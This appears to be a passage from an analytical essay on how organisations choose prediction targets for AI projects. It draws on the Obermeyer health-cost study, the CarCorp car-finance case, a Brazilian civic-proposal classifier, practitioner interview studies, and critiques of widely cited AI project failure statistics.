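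The model treated Black and White patients alike when judged by its own target, cost. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This difference arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the spending gap to barriers to care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients.

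The researchers had the underlying records, so they could change the target and keep everything else the same. They trained three new models in the same way on a random two-thirds of the data, without race as an input, and tested them on the remaining third. The models predicted total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year, respectively. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

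| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise that the three models captured similar shares of each outcome while selecting very different people. The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. But the differences in the outcomes are not trivial. In a group of the same size, the model trained on chronic conditions captured about 40 per cent more illness than the model trained on total cost. It captured about a quarter less of the total cost but almost as much of the avoidable cost, which such programmes mainly work to prevent. On these figures, total cost was a poor target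 even for a hospital that cared only about saving money through the programme.

The paper's most quoted figure, a Black share of 46.5 per cent among selected patients, comes from a different calculation and is easy to misread. The researchers started with the group the commercial model selected, which was 17.7 per cent Black. They reached the higher share by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. These swaps relied on health records from the year the model was meant to predict, so no hospital could have made them at the time. The 26.7 per cent in the table is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

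### What happened when the label changed

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers then suggested keeping the model's inputs and training process but replacing its target, future cost, with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. With this change, the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. This result concerns rankings on existing records. The paper describes it as a first step towards a later version of the product, and has no data on whether more of the sickest patients got a nurse.

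The manufacturer, Optum, did not dispute the numbers but called the conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. It said the cost model was only one of several things meant to inform the selection, above all the doctor's expertise. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, 19.2 per cent of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Drawing the same number of patients at random from each band of risk scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent. The doctors therefore corrected a little of the problem, but much less than a different target would have.

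### What later studies confirm and dispute

Much of the later work uses a synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, so it can check their reasoning but can't show that other hospitals have the same problem. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, trained new models on these data and again found that changing the target had a modest effect on the outcomes captured but changed the share of Black patients by more than ten percentage points. They also examined the choice between nearly equal models, which developers usually worry about more than the choice of target. Changing the weights on the three targets could alter the selection of nearly 5 per cent of patients, compared with about 1 to 2 per cent when switching between near-best models of a single target. However, when the programme had room for the top 10 per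 cent, more than half of the selected patients were the same under every weighting.

Proxies other than cost can have the same problem. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicted whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, as a proxy for having it. The model underestimated the risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, because people who see a doctor less often have fewer chances of a diagnosis. The health target in the hospital comparison may also understate the needs of Black patients, because it relies on chronic conditions, some of which would appear in the records only after a diagnosis.

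By contrast, Milliman (2020), which sells risk models, tested two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. It found no indication of racial bias under a definition adapted from Obermeyer and colleagues. Milliman had an obvious interest in this result, but one product's failure still doesn't establish how common such failures are across the industry.

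The remedy is more disputed. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that better labels can fix such biases. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which Obermeyer co-wrote, gives developers the same advice. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the playbook's claims that algorithms aimed at the wrong target are "far more common" than ones that miss the right target, and that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever inputs it uses. The frequency claim rests on the playbook writers' own work on algorithmic bias, so it is not an estimate for prediction models in general.

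The choice of inputs matters too, so the advice to concentrate on the target and not the inputs is too strong. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, kept future cost as the target and changed the inputs. One model used all 150 available inputs, while the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and selected more Black patients. If two patients are equally ill but one spent more last year, that patient will probably spend more next year too. Past spending therefore improves the prediction of cost, but it also ranks that patient higher without any greater need.

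Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that, among people who are alike on the other inputs, an extra input rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the model is linear in that input, adding it improves predictions of the proxy but worsens predictions of the true outcome. The usual advice to include every input holds when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. A team that has to use a poor target can therefore reduce the damage by dropping harmful inputs, but it needs either some observations of the true outcome or a theory of how the proxy came about to identify them.

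A better label also leaves part of the problem in place. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that even a model of actual severity of illness leaves a gap between recorded and counterfactual outcomes, like the one in the example of the housing advisers' visits. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found in the released data that cost misclassified patients' health at substantially different rates among people enrolled in the programme and people who were not. A single correction for these errors would therefore not suit both groups.

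Finding a better target may require little data when the records already contain one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a statistical measure could identify the least biased of the three targets using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data. The method chooses among recorded outcomes, so it would not help an office whose files lack a good one.

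### A stated need with a cost target

The commercial model's stated goal was to predict patients' complex health needs so that a programme could manage them. Although this goal addressed a recognisable need, the model learned to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues do not report how the manufacturer chose that target, and the case fits more than one explanation. The manufacturer may have chosen cost because it was well measured and already in the claims data. It may also have followed common practice in the industry, since the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used models.

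The other explanation is financial. The patients in the study were covered by contracts that, according to Government Technology, pass financial risk for the cost of care to doctors and hospitals. Obermeyer and colleagues call the cost target reasonable because the programme aimed at least partly to reduce costs. A hospital with such a contract aims to save money as well as meet its patients' needs, and future cost looks like a sensible measure of both. Calling this a failure of technology-first scoping would therefore be a guess.

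The case does count against relying on a general statement of need. "Complex health needs" could defensibly be measured as total cost, avoidable cost or chronic illness. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* says to specify, before anyone touches the data, exactly what information would be most useful to the person making the decision. For a programme with a limited number of nurses, that is how much each patient would gain from having one. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems avoid this harder question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Predicting any of the three targets would leave that assumption untested.

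## Close studies of teams deciding what to predict

Obermeyer and colleagues could show what the hospital's model predicted, but not how the manufacturer came to choose cost. To learn how teams make such choices, researchers have to observe a team, interview data scientists about past projects, or read a project's files. Three studies have done this in detail. None compares projects that began differently, but each gives reasons why teams chose their targets.

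### From a good lead to a credit score above 500

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) followed a car-finance project at a large American e-commerce and media company. One of them worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, with the company's permission to study the team. They conducted more than 50 interviews, took over 400 pages of notes, and gave everyone pseudonyms.

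The project belonged to a subsidiary, CarCorp, which sold "leads" to car dealers. A lead is the record of someone who wants a car loan but has poor credit or a short credit history. People submitted their details online so that dealers would contact them. A project manager at CarCorp wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The project began with a business need, but its scoping wasn't fully need-first because the request already included the technology.

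Nobody had recorded lead "quality", and staff disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined a good lead as a financeable one, meaning the person could get a loan.

Financeability turned out to depend on the dealer, because each had its own approval process. The team therefore decided to predict dealers' decisions and send each lead to the dealer most likely to approve it. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but it had little data on which ones dealers had approved, because few dealers shared this information and they had little reason to. The data scientists told CarCorp to invest in collecting more. In the meantime, the two teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

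They turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. But CarCorp couldn't look these up either. US law bars it from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau without their explicit consent, and borrowers had no reason to give that consent to a company that doesn't lend. Some of CarCorp's business partners supplied approximate ranges, such as 476–525, for about 100,000 leads, roughly a tenth of the total. These ranges helped CarCorp predict who could get a loan, so the business team asked whether a model could predict the range for everyone else.

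The partners' credit score ranges overlapped. For example, one partner might put a score of 490 in 476–525 and another in 451–500. Business analysts said that, according to market research and some word of mouth, people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. If only that threshold mattered, the team could ignore most of the overlaps, so it redefined a good lead as one with a credit score above 500.

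The 476–525 range contained many leads and straddled the threshold. The data scientist on the project tried many ways to separate the people in it, but the models did at best slightly better than a coin toss. Free tax statistics by postcode did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but would have had to pay before finding out whether the data was useful, and decided against it. Two months later, the company halted the project for lack of progress.

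Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, describe evidently the same project under other pseudonyms. In their account, the data scientist did reach an accuracy of 76 per cent, but only by deleting every lead in the 476–525 range, the borderline cases where a prediction would have been most useful. By "accuracy", Passi and Jackson mean the share of leads labelled above 500 that really were above 500, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the remaining leads were above 500. The business team disliked the numbers, did not understand how the model produced them, and would not agree even to a pilot.

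### What the chain left out

Each link in this chain was defensible, since credit scores affect dealers' decisions and those decisions determine who gets a loan. But the correlation with lead quality can weaken with each added link. Suppose that each measure is related to the earlier ones only through its neighbour, a condition like the one in the example of the two targets. Correlations then multiply along the chain. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented and generous figure), a score above 500 would correlate with lead quality at 0.8³, or about 0.51. A model whose predictions correlated with that target at 0.7 would correlate with lead quality at only 0.36.

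The people involved also began to judge the project by its latest target. A business analyst explained the failure by saying that there is roughly one reason for good credit and a thousand for bad credit, most of which the data could not capture. This explains why credit scores are hard to predict among people who mostly have bad ones, but not why CarCorp could not send dealers better leads, which the manager had asked for.

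The brief never included the borrowers' need. Passi and Barocas mention that people in this market often don't know where they can borrow and have trouble negotiating interest rates. The goal in a brief written for them might have been a car loan they could afford to repay. Neither the interest rate nor repayment appears in the chain, so even a perfect match between leads and dealers would have left both out. Records of dealers' approvals would have given CarCorp a more valid target for its own need, but not for the borrowers'.

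The choice between the two later targets still mattered to borrowers. If CarCorp had matched leads to dealers, nearly everyone would have had some chance of reaching one. With the credit-score target, people with scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even those whom some dealers would have financed. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. A matching model would learn from dealers' past decisions and so repeat any prejudice in them, while the credit-score model might send dealers people they had previously overlooked. The staff did not openly debate any of this, and the cost and availability of data influenced the target far more than anyone's view of what was fair.

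CarCorp never used the model, so the case shows how a proxy target comes about but not how it affects people. Passi and Barocas chose this project because it made the work of formulating the problem especially visible. They report similar dynamics in several other projects at the company but describe none in the same detail.

### When making do works

Guerdan and colleagues call what happened at CarCorp "swapping", one of five strategies that data scientists use to revise a target. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, they interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare between September and December 2023. Each interviewee described a past project and then considered possible targets for a hypothetical one, first without and then with charts showing how well models predicted each target.

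The interviewees balanced five criteria. Besides validity and predictability, they considered:

- simplicity, how easily they can explain and maintain the target;
- portability, whether the same definition will work in another hospital or school district;
- resource requirements, the time and money it takes.

They were stricter about some of the five than others. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive accuracy. One required at least 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. They were more flexible about validity, which has no single score. In several projects, Guerdan and colleagues saw signs of "standard erosion", where people relaxed their standards for validity over successive revisions to gain accuracy or simplicity. This resembles the drift towards predictable targets in the student experiment, but here the people were mostly experienced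 and the projects were real.

Swapping means replacing one outcome with another when the first fails on some criterion. One interviewee wanted to predict health complications from diabetes and began with a cardiovascular outcome, but it was hard to predict. The interviewee switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already in the data. The new target was controversial because some of the model's inputs were close to the definition of the outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had learned anything beyond that definition. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more if the model were being used in a clinic.

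Composing means building one target from several outcomes. Another interviewee wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students and thought that school grades alone reflected too many other things. The solution was to predict each student's grades from standardised test scores and take the difference:

work ethic = actual grades − grades predicted from test scores

Suppose a student's test scores predict a grade average of 3.4 but the actual average is 2.9. The interviewee would read the difference of −0.5 as a sign of poor work ethic, but it could just as well reflect a part-time job or a strict school. Some evidence supported the interviewee's reading, since these difference scores closely matched which students later stayed on and graduated. While teaching a first-year class, the interviewee also noticed that students with low difference scores were more willing to copy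 homework.

The remaining strategies are piggybacking (borrowing a target or measure from earlier work), refining (adjusting a target's definition in small steps), and bridging (replacing an outcome with one that is easier to measure, after checking it against the harder one where possible). Piggybacking saves effort but can fail unexpectedly. One team building an essay-scoring tool adopted the most prominent accuracy measure in its field, and the resulting model almost never gave the top mark. Some students rewrote an essay dozens of times trying to get it. The team then switched to a measure that left some chance of a perfect score.

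Guerdan and colleagues argue that making do with available data can also produce good targets, including some that nobody would have thought of in advance. Their best example is bridging. A data scientist at an online learning company wanted to know whether changes to its lessons had helped poor readers. Only a small fraction of schools had supplied reading-test scores, and more testing would have taken up pupils' time. Based on an idea from another paper, the data scientist thought performance on an early lesson in the software was a good proxy for reading ability. The data scientist trained a model to predict test scores from how pupils worked through that lesson, checked it against the scores the company did have, and applied it to everyone else. The analysis indicated that the changes had helped poor readers a lot.

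This is a sensible use of limited data, but it is weaker evidence for the benefits of scarcity than Guerdan and colleagues suggest. The same data scientist said that a team with all the data it needed would have collected test results for everyone. The workaround was cheaper and easier on the pupils, but the data scientist would still have preferred the direct measure.

Somebody had compared each of the more convincing makeshift targets with the thing it stood for, or with something close to it. The learning company had test scores for some pupils. A data scientist defining animal diseases went through 20 to 30 rounds with a vet, who read clinical notes and picked out animals that the current definition had misclassified. The diabetes project had no such comparison, and the argument for its new target was largely that a model could predict it. Whether a team starts from a concept or a database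 may therefore matter less than whether it obtains some observations of Y*, the outcome it really wants to know about.

Such observations can also come from an unrepresentative group of people. One interviewee built a model to flag patients in general care who might have coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already seemed ill, another case of the selective-labels problem. The project had strong support and was moving towards completion, but the interviewee found no workaround and dropped it. The interviewee later found a statistical method designed for this kind of data, one that few people with a machine-learning background learn.

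These are people's accounts of their own work, and in most cases they also judged whether it succeeded. Guerdan and colleagues recruited them through professional networks and required training or experience in education or healthcare. They acknowledge that the most inventive examples often came from highly experienced people, and that novices may have fewer strategies. They also don't sort the projects by starting point, so the interviews can't show whether technology-first teams relax their standards of validity more often than others.

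### A classifier in search of its categories

A team in Brazil had plenty of data but had not settled on a use for them. The national participation platform invites citizens to submit proposals on public policy, from the government's multi-year plan to climate and culture, and agencies are supposed to analyse the proposals and respond formally. By March 2026, the platform had collected more than 60,000 proposals. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) reconstruct 15 months of work on a program to sort the proposals by theme. They analysed 43 items from the project, including code changes, notebooks, presentations and meeting notes, and then interviewed six people who had worked on or overseen it.

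Everyone recognised that there were too many proposals to read by hand, but the government had not asked for AI; the team that ran the platform offered it. The agreed work plan did not mention AI, and the government body responsible for the platform approved the idea separately. That body's director recalled that outsiders expected the platform to have AI, "almost a certificate that you are riding the wave". The team had possible uses in mind, such as reports for managers and recommendations for citizens, but it was extracting and testing topics before anyone had defined a service that would use them. According to the project's coordinator, classification became a clearer product only at a workshop almost two years later.

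Ferreira and colleagues use "requirement" to mean any condition the system had to meet before people would accept, integrate or use it. They also looked for the criteria people used to accept results, evaluate the system, or judge whether the project was worthwhile. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, and counted how many the team had stated explicitly in a meeting note or on its issue tracker.

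| Type | Reconstructed | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| What the system should do | 21 | 13 |
| Qualities the system should have | 12 | 6 |
| When to accept a result | 23 | 13 |
| How to evaluate the system | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |

The team wrote down only 38 of the 95 items. These included more than half of the functions it wanted, but none of the 17 success criteria, which come closest to a statement of need. There is no comparable count for a need-first project, so recording 40 per cent may be normal for software of this kind. The missing success criteria are harder to excuse, because without an agreed idea of success nobody can say whether the classifier has met a need.

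Without an agreed purpose, the team had trouble choosing categories. At first it used topic modelling, which groups similar texts without preset themes. The government body, the AI team and the platform's moderators then passed a dictionary of categories back and forth for some time. When it seemed nearly finished, someone rejected it on business grounds. When the team asked for a vocabulary it could use instead, the suggestion was the *Vocabulário Controlado de Governo Eletrônico* (VCGE), a controlled vocabulary the federal administration uses to label its information.

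Gama and Rodrigues (2018), in *O vocabulário controlado do governo eletrônico*, date the vocabulary to 2010 and describe it as a tool for indexing government information. It has 26 top-level themes, such as energy, housing and sanitation. The team first used the vocabulary for comparison, then added its terms to the topic model to steer the groups towards official themes. Eventually the team trained a supervised classifier with categories adapted from the vocabulary. Ferreira and colleagues found no requirements document recording this change.

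Interviewees gave different reasons for choosing the vocabulary. It was available, covered every agency and topic, used terms managers knew, and gave the team an official source to point to if anyone asked where the themes came from. The director said the government body that suggested it considered it the best available at the time, but not good. Nobody reported choosing it because it captured what citizens were asking for. The director called it "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". Gama and Rodrigues cite a similar criticism in earlier research, that the classifications on Brazilian government websites were closer to the logic of the state than to that of society. The director also said almost every proposal involves several policies, but the team limited the output to two categories to keep it simple.

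The vocabulary may have been a reasonable choice for the managers, who report on public policy in these terms. A list of proposals under "sanitation" could help them find the right department. The same list might serve a citizen badly if they want an answer to a proposal about domestic violence. Approving the project did not settle which of these groups would use the results. Managers assessed whether the categories made sense for their field, but Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that either group had confirmed the classification was useful in practice.

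### Agreement with the official vocabulary

*Semantic Clustering of Civic Proposals*, an earlier technical paper on the same platform, shows how a vocabulary can become the standard of success. Ferreira, da Silva and colleagues (2025) had a language model label proposals with VCGE terms and treated those labels as the correct answers. They then compared an ordinary topic model with one that gave extra weight to VCGE words. With the extra weight, agreement with the top-level labels rose from 0.21 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is identical grouping. On another measure of agreement, it improved by only about 2 per cent.

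The extra words and the "correct" labels came from the same vocabulary, so some improvement was to be expected. The improvement is not evidence that the themes helped anyone. The paper also suggests that citizens will trust the process more when they see their contributions grouped under official categories, but it did not test this with citizens.

The later case study found little more evidence of usefulness. There was no shared threshold for an acceptable classification, and domain experts who examined a sample thought it was "still very far off". One participant said nobody had evaluated whether the feature was useful. Ferreira and colleagues also found no evidence that the supervised classifier had reached the live platform. A state-owned company controlled the servers and the production database, and the team lacked the credentials to write its categories there. One interviewee said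 the electoral calendar had blocked a solution that the team considered ready, although nobody had measured whether it was ready.

The study's first author had been an engineer on the AI team since January 2025, which gave the study access to the team. The same person conducted all the interviews and did most of the analysis. Another author reviewed the coding of the interviews, but colleagues may still have softened their criticism when speaking to a teammate. The reconstruction also relied on the team's own files and included no government documents, so requirements are more likely to appear to have come from the team. Several interviewees support the claim that AI came before a use for it. But for two of the three early episodes behind that claim, the interviews add little, and the evidence is mainly technical records.

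### What the starting point explains

CarCorp's prediction target moved away from what the manager wanted mostly because the company lacked data. It had to define "quality" whatever data it had, but it moved from dealers' decisions to credit scores because dealers did not share their decisions. It then settled for two classes because the scores it had were approximate and inconsistent. A better statement of the business need would not have supplied the missing data. If dealers had shared their decisions, the team could probably have predicted those, which were much closer to what the manager wanted. CarCorp therefore shows that starting from a need is not always enough to prevent a poor proxy target.

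Data shortage explains less in the Brazilian project. The team did lack labelled examples, but another 60,000 proposals would not have helped, because nobody had decided what the labels were for. The project's starting point is a more plausible cause. A manager who had asked for a way to send proposals to the right department could at least have rejected categories that didn't serve that purpose. But a lack of sponsorship could also explain the problem. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish approving an initiative from sponsoring it, which means continuing to set priorities and remove obstacles. The classifier had approval but no sponsor, and several organisations each held part of the authority over it. A public project that began with a clear need could have run into the same difficulty.

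The two projects also suggest a change to Premise 1, the claim that technology-first teams choose a target by how well a model can predict it. CarCorp's staff chose credit scores because they already had some, and only later learned that a model could barely predict them near the threshold. The Brazilian team adopted the VCGE because it existed and was official. Both teams chose a target by its availability, and predictability mattered only later, if at all. The diabetes project fits the original premise better. Remedies that change how teams see accuracy scores, either by hiding them or by showing them next to relevance scores as in the student experiment, would not have given CarCorp any more data on dealers' decisions.

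The starting point may matter more for whether anyone stops a bad project. CarCorp's business staff had asked for better leads and could refuse a model that did not seem to provide them. Nobody in the Brazilian project had that role, and work continued without a written criterion of success. But two projects in different countries and sectors are weak evidence for a general rule, and the data scientist who dropped the coeliac model did so despite strong support for it. Only counts across many organisations could show how often teams start with a model and have nobody who can refuse it.

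CarCorp's business staff refused the pilot, objecting that the numbers were too low and the model too hard to understand. Even this refusal did not test whether credit scores were a valid stand-in for what CarCorp had set out to improve. If the scores had been easier to predict, the staff might well have approved the pilot, and CarCorp could have started sorting people by a measure three steps away from its original goal.

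## Interviews and counts across many projects

Hardly anyone records how AI projects begin, so it is hard to establish how often they start from a technology and whether those that do turn out worse. The closest thing to a count is *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a study based on interviews with 45 practitioners in 28 organisations. About half were machine-learning specialists, and only five were managers. All worked on software that was in use or meant to go into use.

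In 13 of the organisations, the team built a model first and a product around it later, so the model's abilities usually shaped the product's requirements. In another 13, the team started from a product, often one that already existed, and worked out what a model would have to do for it. The remaining two worked on the model and the product in parallel.

Nahar and colleagues' interviews don't establish that nearly half of AI projects are technology-first. They chose interviewees for variety and recruited them through personal networks, events and LinkedIn, so the proportions don't represent AI projects in general. They also sorted organisations by the order of the work, which doesn't always reflect the reason for it. One of the model-first teams was building health software for a government client, and that client may well have come with a need. A product-first team is not necessarily need-first,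 since it may be adding a machine-learning feature to an existing product to match its competitors.

### Problems on both paths

Model-first teams sometimes received a data set and an instruction to predict something accurately, with no further context. When they dealt with clients themselves, they tended to ask about the model and neglect the rest of the product. One team's customers liked the results but not how the system looked and worked.

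Product teams that left data scientists out of early discussions could promise things no model can do, or fail to identify the data a model would need. One data scientist in a product-first organisation had no say in what data the team would use.

Nahar and colleagues list the interviewees who raised each problem and the path each organisation followed. The table combines the two lists to show, for each problem, how many organisations on each path had at least one interviewee who raised it.

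| Problem | Model-first (of 13) | Product-first (of 13) | Parallel (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model team had to guess the purpose behind sparse requirements | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The model team had to understand the whole product to work out its own task | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Goals started vague and changed as people saw models | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Product staff or managers knew too little about machine learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
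| The model team could not tell when the model was good enough | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The first two rows fit the case against technology-first scoping, because people who don't know what a model is for are poorly equipped to choose a valid target. The third row weakens that case, since starting from a product did not guarantee a clear goal. The counts are only suggestive because the interviews did not follow a fixed questionnaire, so an organisation missing from a row may not have discussed that problem.

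The labels are also loose. The paper's example of an unrealistic product team, a project manager who wanted to claim that a model had no false positives, comes from an organisation it lists as model-first. So does its main example of a product-first team failing to give the model team clear requirements. Perhaps these organisations ran several projects in different ways.

The two parallel organisations reported fewer problems with requirements, because data scientists took part in the negotiations and could reject unrealistic demands early. This is plausible, but two cases are very little evidence. If half of all organisations had few such problems regardless of the order they worked in, two picked at random would both have few problems a quarter of the time. Product engineers in both parallel organisations still had to rewrite the data scientists' code, and one organisation lost knowledge,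 and even a model, when staff left.

Whatever the path, model teams rarely received requirements beyond accuracy, privacy and security. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their systems performed in use. This gives some support to Premise 3, that no later check measures validity, although such data may not measure validity either. As at CarCorp, teams often chose their data based on what was available. Those that depended on another department's records tended to use whatever they could eventually get.

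Nahar and colleagues found that people struggle to write realistic product requirements without some early modelling to learn what is feasible, and they do not recommend a strict sequence from need to product to model. A need-first team can also model early, provided it doesn't redefine the need to fit the model.

### What practitioners blame

*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, looks more directly at why projects fail. It draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and academia. The researchers chose people with at least five years' experience of building models and did not sample projects.

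RAND identified five leading causes of failure:

- people misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem that AI is supposed to solve;
- the organisation lacks the data to train a useful model;
- the organisation cares more about using the latest technology than about solving a real problem for its users;
- it has not invested enough in the infrastructure to manage data and deploy models;
- the problem is too hard for current AI.

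The third is close to an explicit description of technology-first scoping. One interviewee described being told to use AI where simple if-then rules would have been enough, according to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* The pressure can also come from technical staff, and RAND discusses these "bottom-up" failures separately from those that leaders cause. One of its recommendations is to focus on the problem, not the technology.

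With the first cause, the business has a real need but still gets a proxy goal, because nobody states the need precisely enough. In RAND's example, business leaders ask for an algorithm that sets the price of a product. They need the price with the greatest profit margin, but the data scientists build a model that finds the price that sells the most items. The hospital programme had a similar problem, because "complex health needs" could mean cost or illness.

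RAND's interviewees blamed leadership more than anything else. *Why 84% of AI projects fail* (Vyborov, 2025) turns this into a claim that leaders cause 84 per cent of AI failures, and attributes the figure to RAND. But RAND interviewed people and did not examine a set of failed projects, so a percentage from its interviews can only describe the share of interviewees who blamed leaders.

The findings also depend on who was interviewed. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of RAND's interviewees were not managers, so they may have been inclined to blame the people above them. In Kahn's *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (2022), the chief executive of the AI company Aible makes the opposite complaint, that data scientists too often lose track of the bottom line. Mailach and Siegmund's *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2026) provides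 a partial check because it draws on leaders' accounts. Their earlier work also found that causes often lay in the organisation, and that better tools might relieve only the symptoms. Agreement between engineers and leaders makes an organisational explanation more credible, but it doesn't identify technology-first scoping as the cause.

### "More than 80 per cent of AI projects fail"

Many articles cite RAND for the claim that over 80 per cent of AI projects fail. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail*, for instance, presents this as RAND's finding and adds that the rate is twice that of technology startups without AI. RAND's 65 interviews could not have produced a failure rate, and it introduced the number with the words "by some estimates". It compared AI projects with other information technology projects, not startups.

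A year earlier, Bojinov (2023) had written in *Keep Your AI Projects on Track*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, that "some estimates" put the failure rate as high as 80 per cent, almost double that of corporate IT projects a decade before. The article names no source for these estimates. The wording changed from "as high as 80%" to "more than 80 per cent" between the two publications, with no new count to support the change.

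A similar, older figure has a clearer origin. Gartner (2018), a research and advisory firm, predicted that through 2022, 85 per cent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that writers misread this as a finding that 85 per cent of AI projects fail to deliver. Gartner's figure was a forecast, and a system that produces some erroneous outcomes can stay in use for years. The 80 per cent claim may have come from rounding this figure, but their similarity doesn't prove it.

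Later the same year, Gartner's *Survey Finds 70 Percent of AI Projects in Digital Commerce Are Successful* (2018) reported that about 70 per cent of 307 digital commerce organisations using or piloting AI called their projects very or extremely successful. People rating their own projects are likely to be generous, and the survey left out organisations that had given up on AI. Still, this figure comes from an identifiable sample, unlike the 80 per cent claim. That claim might be roughly right under some definition of failure, but it should not be used as evidence.

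### "95 per cent of organisations saw no return"

In July 2025 Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, published *The GenAI Divide*. According to its executive summary, roughly 95 per cent of organisations had seen no measurable return from generative AI. The report worried investors, but Fortune cautioned in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) that they were not reacting to exactly what the research had found.

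Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, tried to reconstruct the 95% figure and could not. NANDA's researchers had 52 interviews with executives and 153 survey responses collected at conferences, and they measured outcomes about six months after a pilot. Estrada (2025), in an early and influential story, reported 150 interviews and 350 survey responses. Estrada also described success as "rapid revenue acceleration", a much stricter standard than achieving any measurable return.

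The closest figure to the 95 per cent claim in the body of the MIT NANDA report is a 5 per cent figure for the successful implementation of custom or task-specific AI tools. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, who read the report several times and found no other support for the claim. Werbach noted that a tool counted as successful only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool with a small positive return would count as unsuccessful.

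The 5 per cent is also ambiguous because, as Raynovich complains, the report's chart does not explain which group its percentages refer to. Going by the chart, 20 out of 100 organisations would pilot a task-specific tool. If 5 per cent of all organisations succeeded, then five of the 20 pilots succeeded and 75 per cent failed. If 5 per cent of the organisations with pilots succeeded, then one of the 20 succeeded and 95 per cent failed. The same chart also shows that 40 per cent successfully implemented general-purpose language models, which is hard to reconcile with 95 per cent getting nothing.

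NANDA develops protocols for AI agents, so it had an interest in showing that existing tools fall short. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, has the opposite bias. It offers more than 130 case studies of companies reporting gains from AI, but concedes that it was looking for successes.

Even if the 95 per cent figure were reliable, it would be weak evidence of whether projects met a need. It is based on whether a tool affected profit within six months, a measure that best suits savings-first projects. A tool would count as a failure if it helped customers but didn't affect profit in that time, and as a success if it raised profit by making complaints harder to file.

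### Newer counts, and systems that governments cancelled

More recent surveys have larger samples but don't sort projects by starting point either. S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 people in late 2024 and found that 60 per cent of organisations investing in AI had implemented generative AI, more than had implemented older kinds of AI. This figure shows how quickly ready-trained models spread, but not why organisations wanted them.

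*Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This is closer to the question, since a project that starts from a tool may well lack a clear goal. But the share of projects abandoned could be much smaller than the share of firms. If 100 firms each ran 20 projects and 55 of the firms dropped one, 55 per cent of firms would have abandoned a project, but fewer than 3 per cent of projects would have been dropped. Stopping a project because nobody can say what it is for may also be a good decision.

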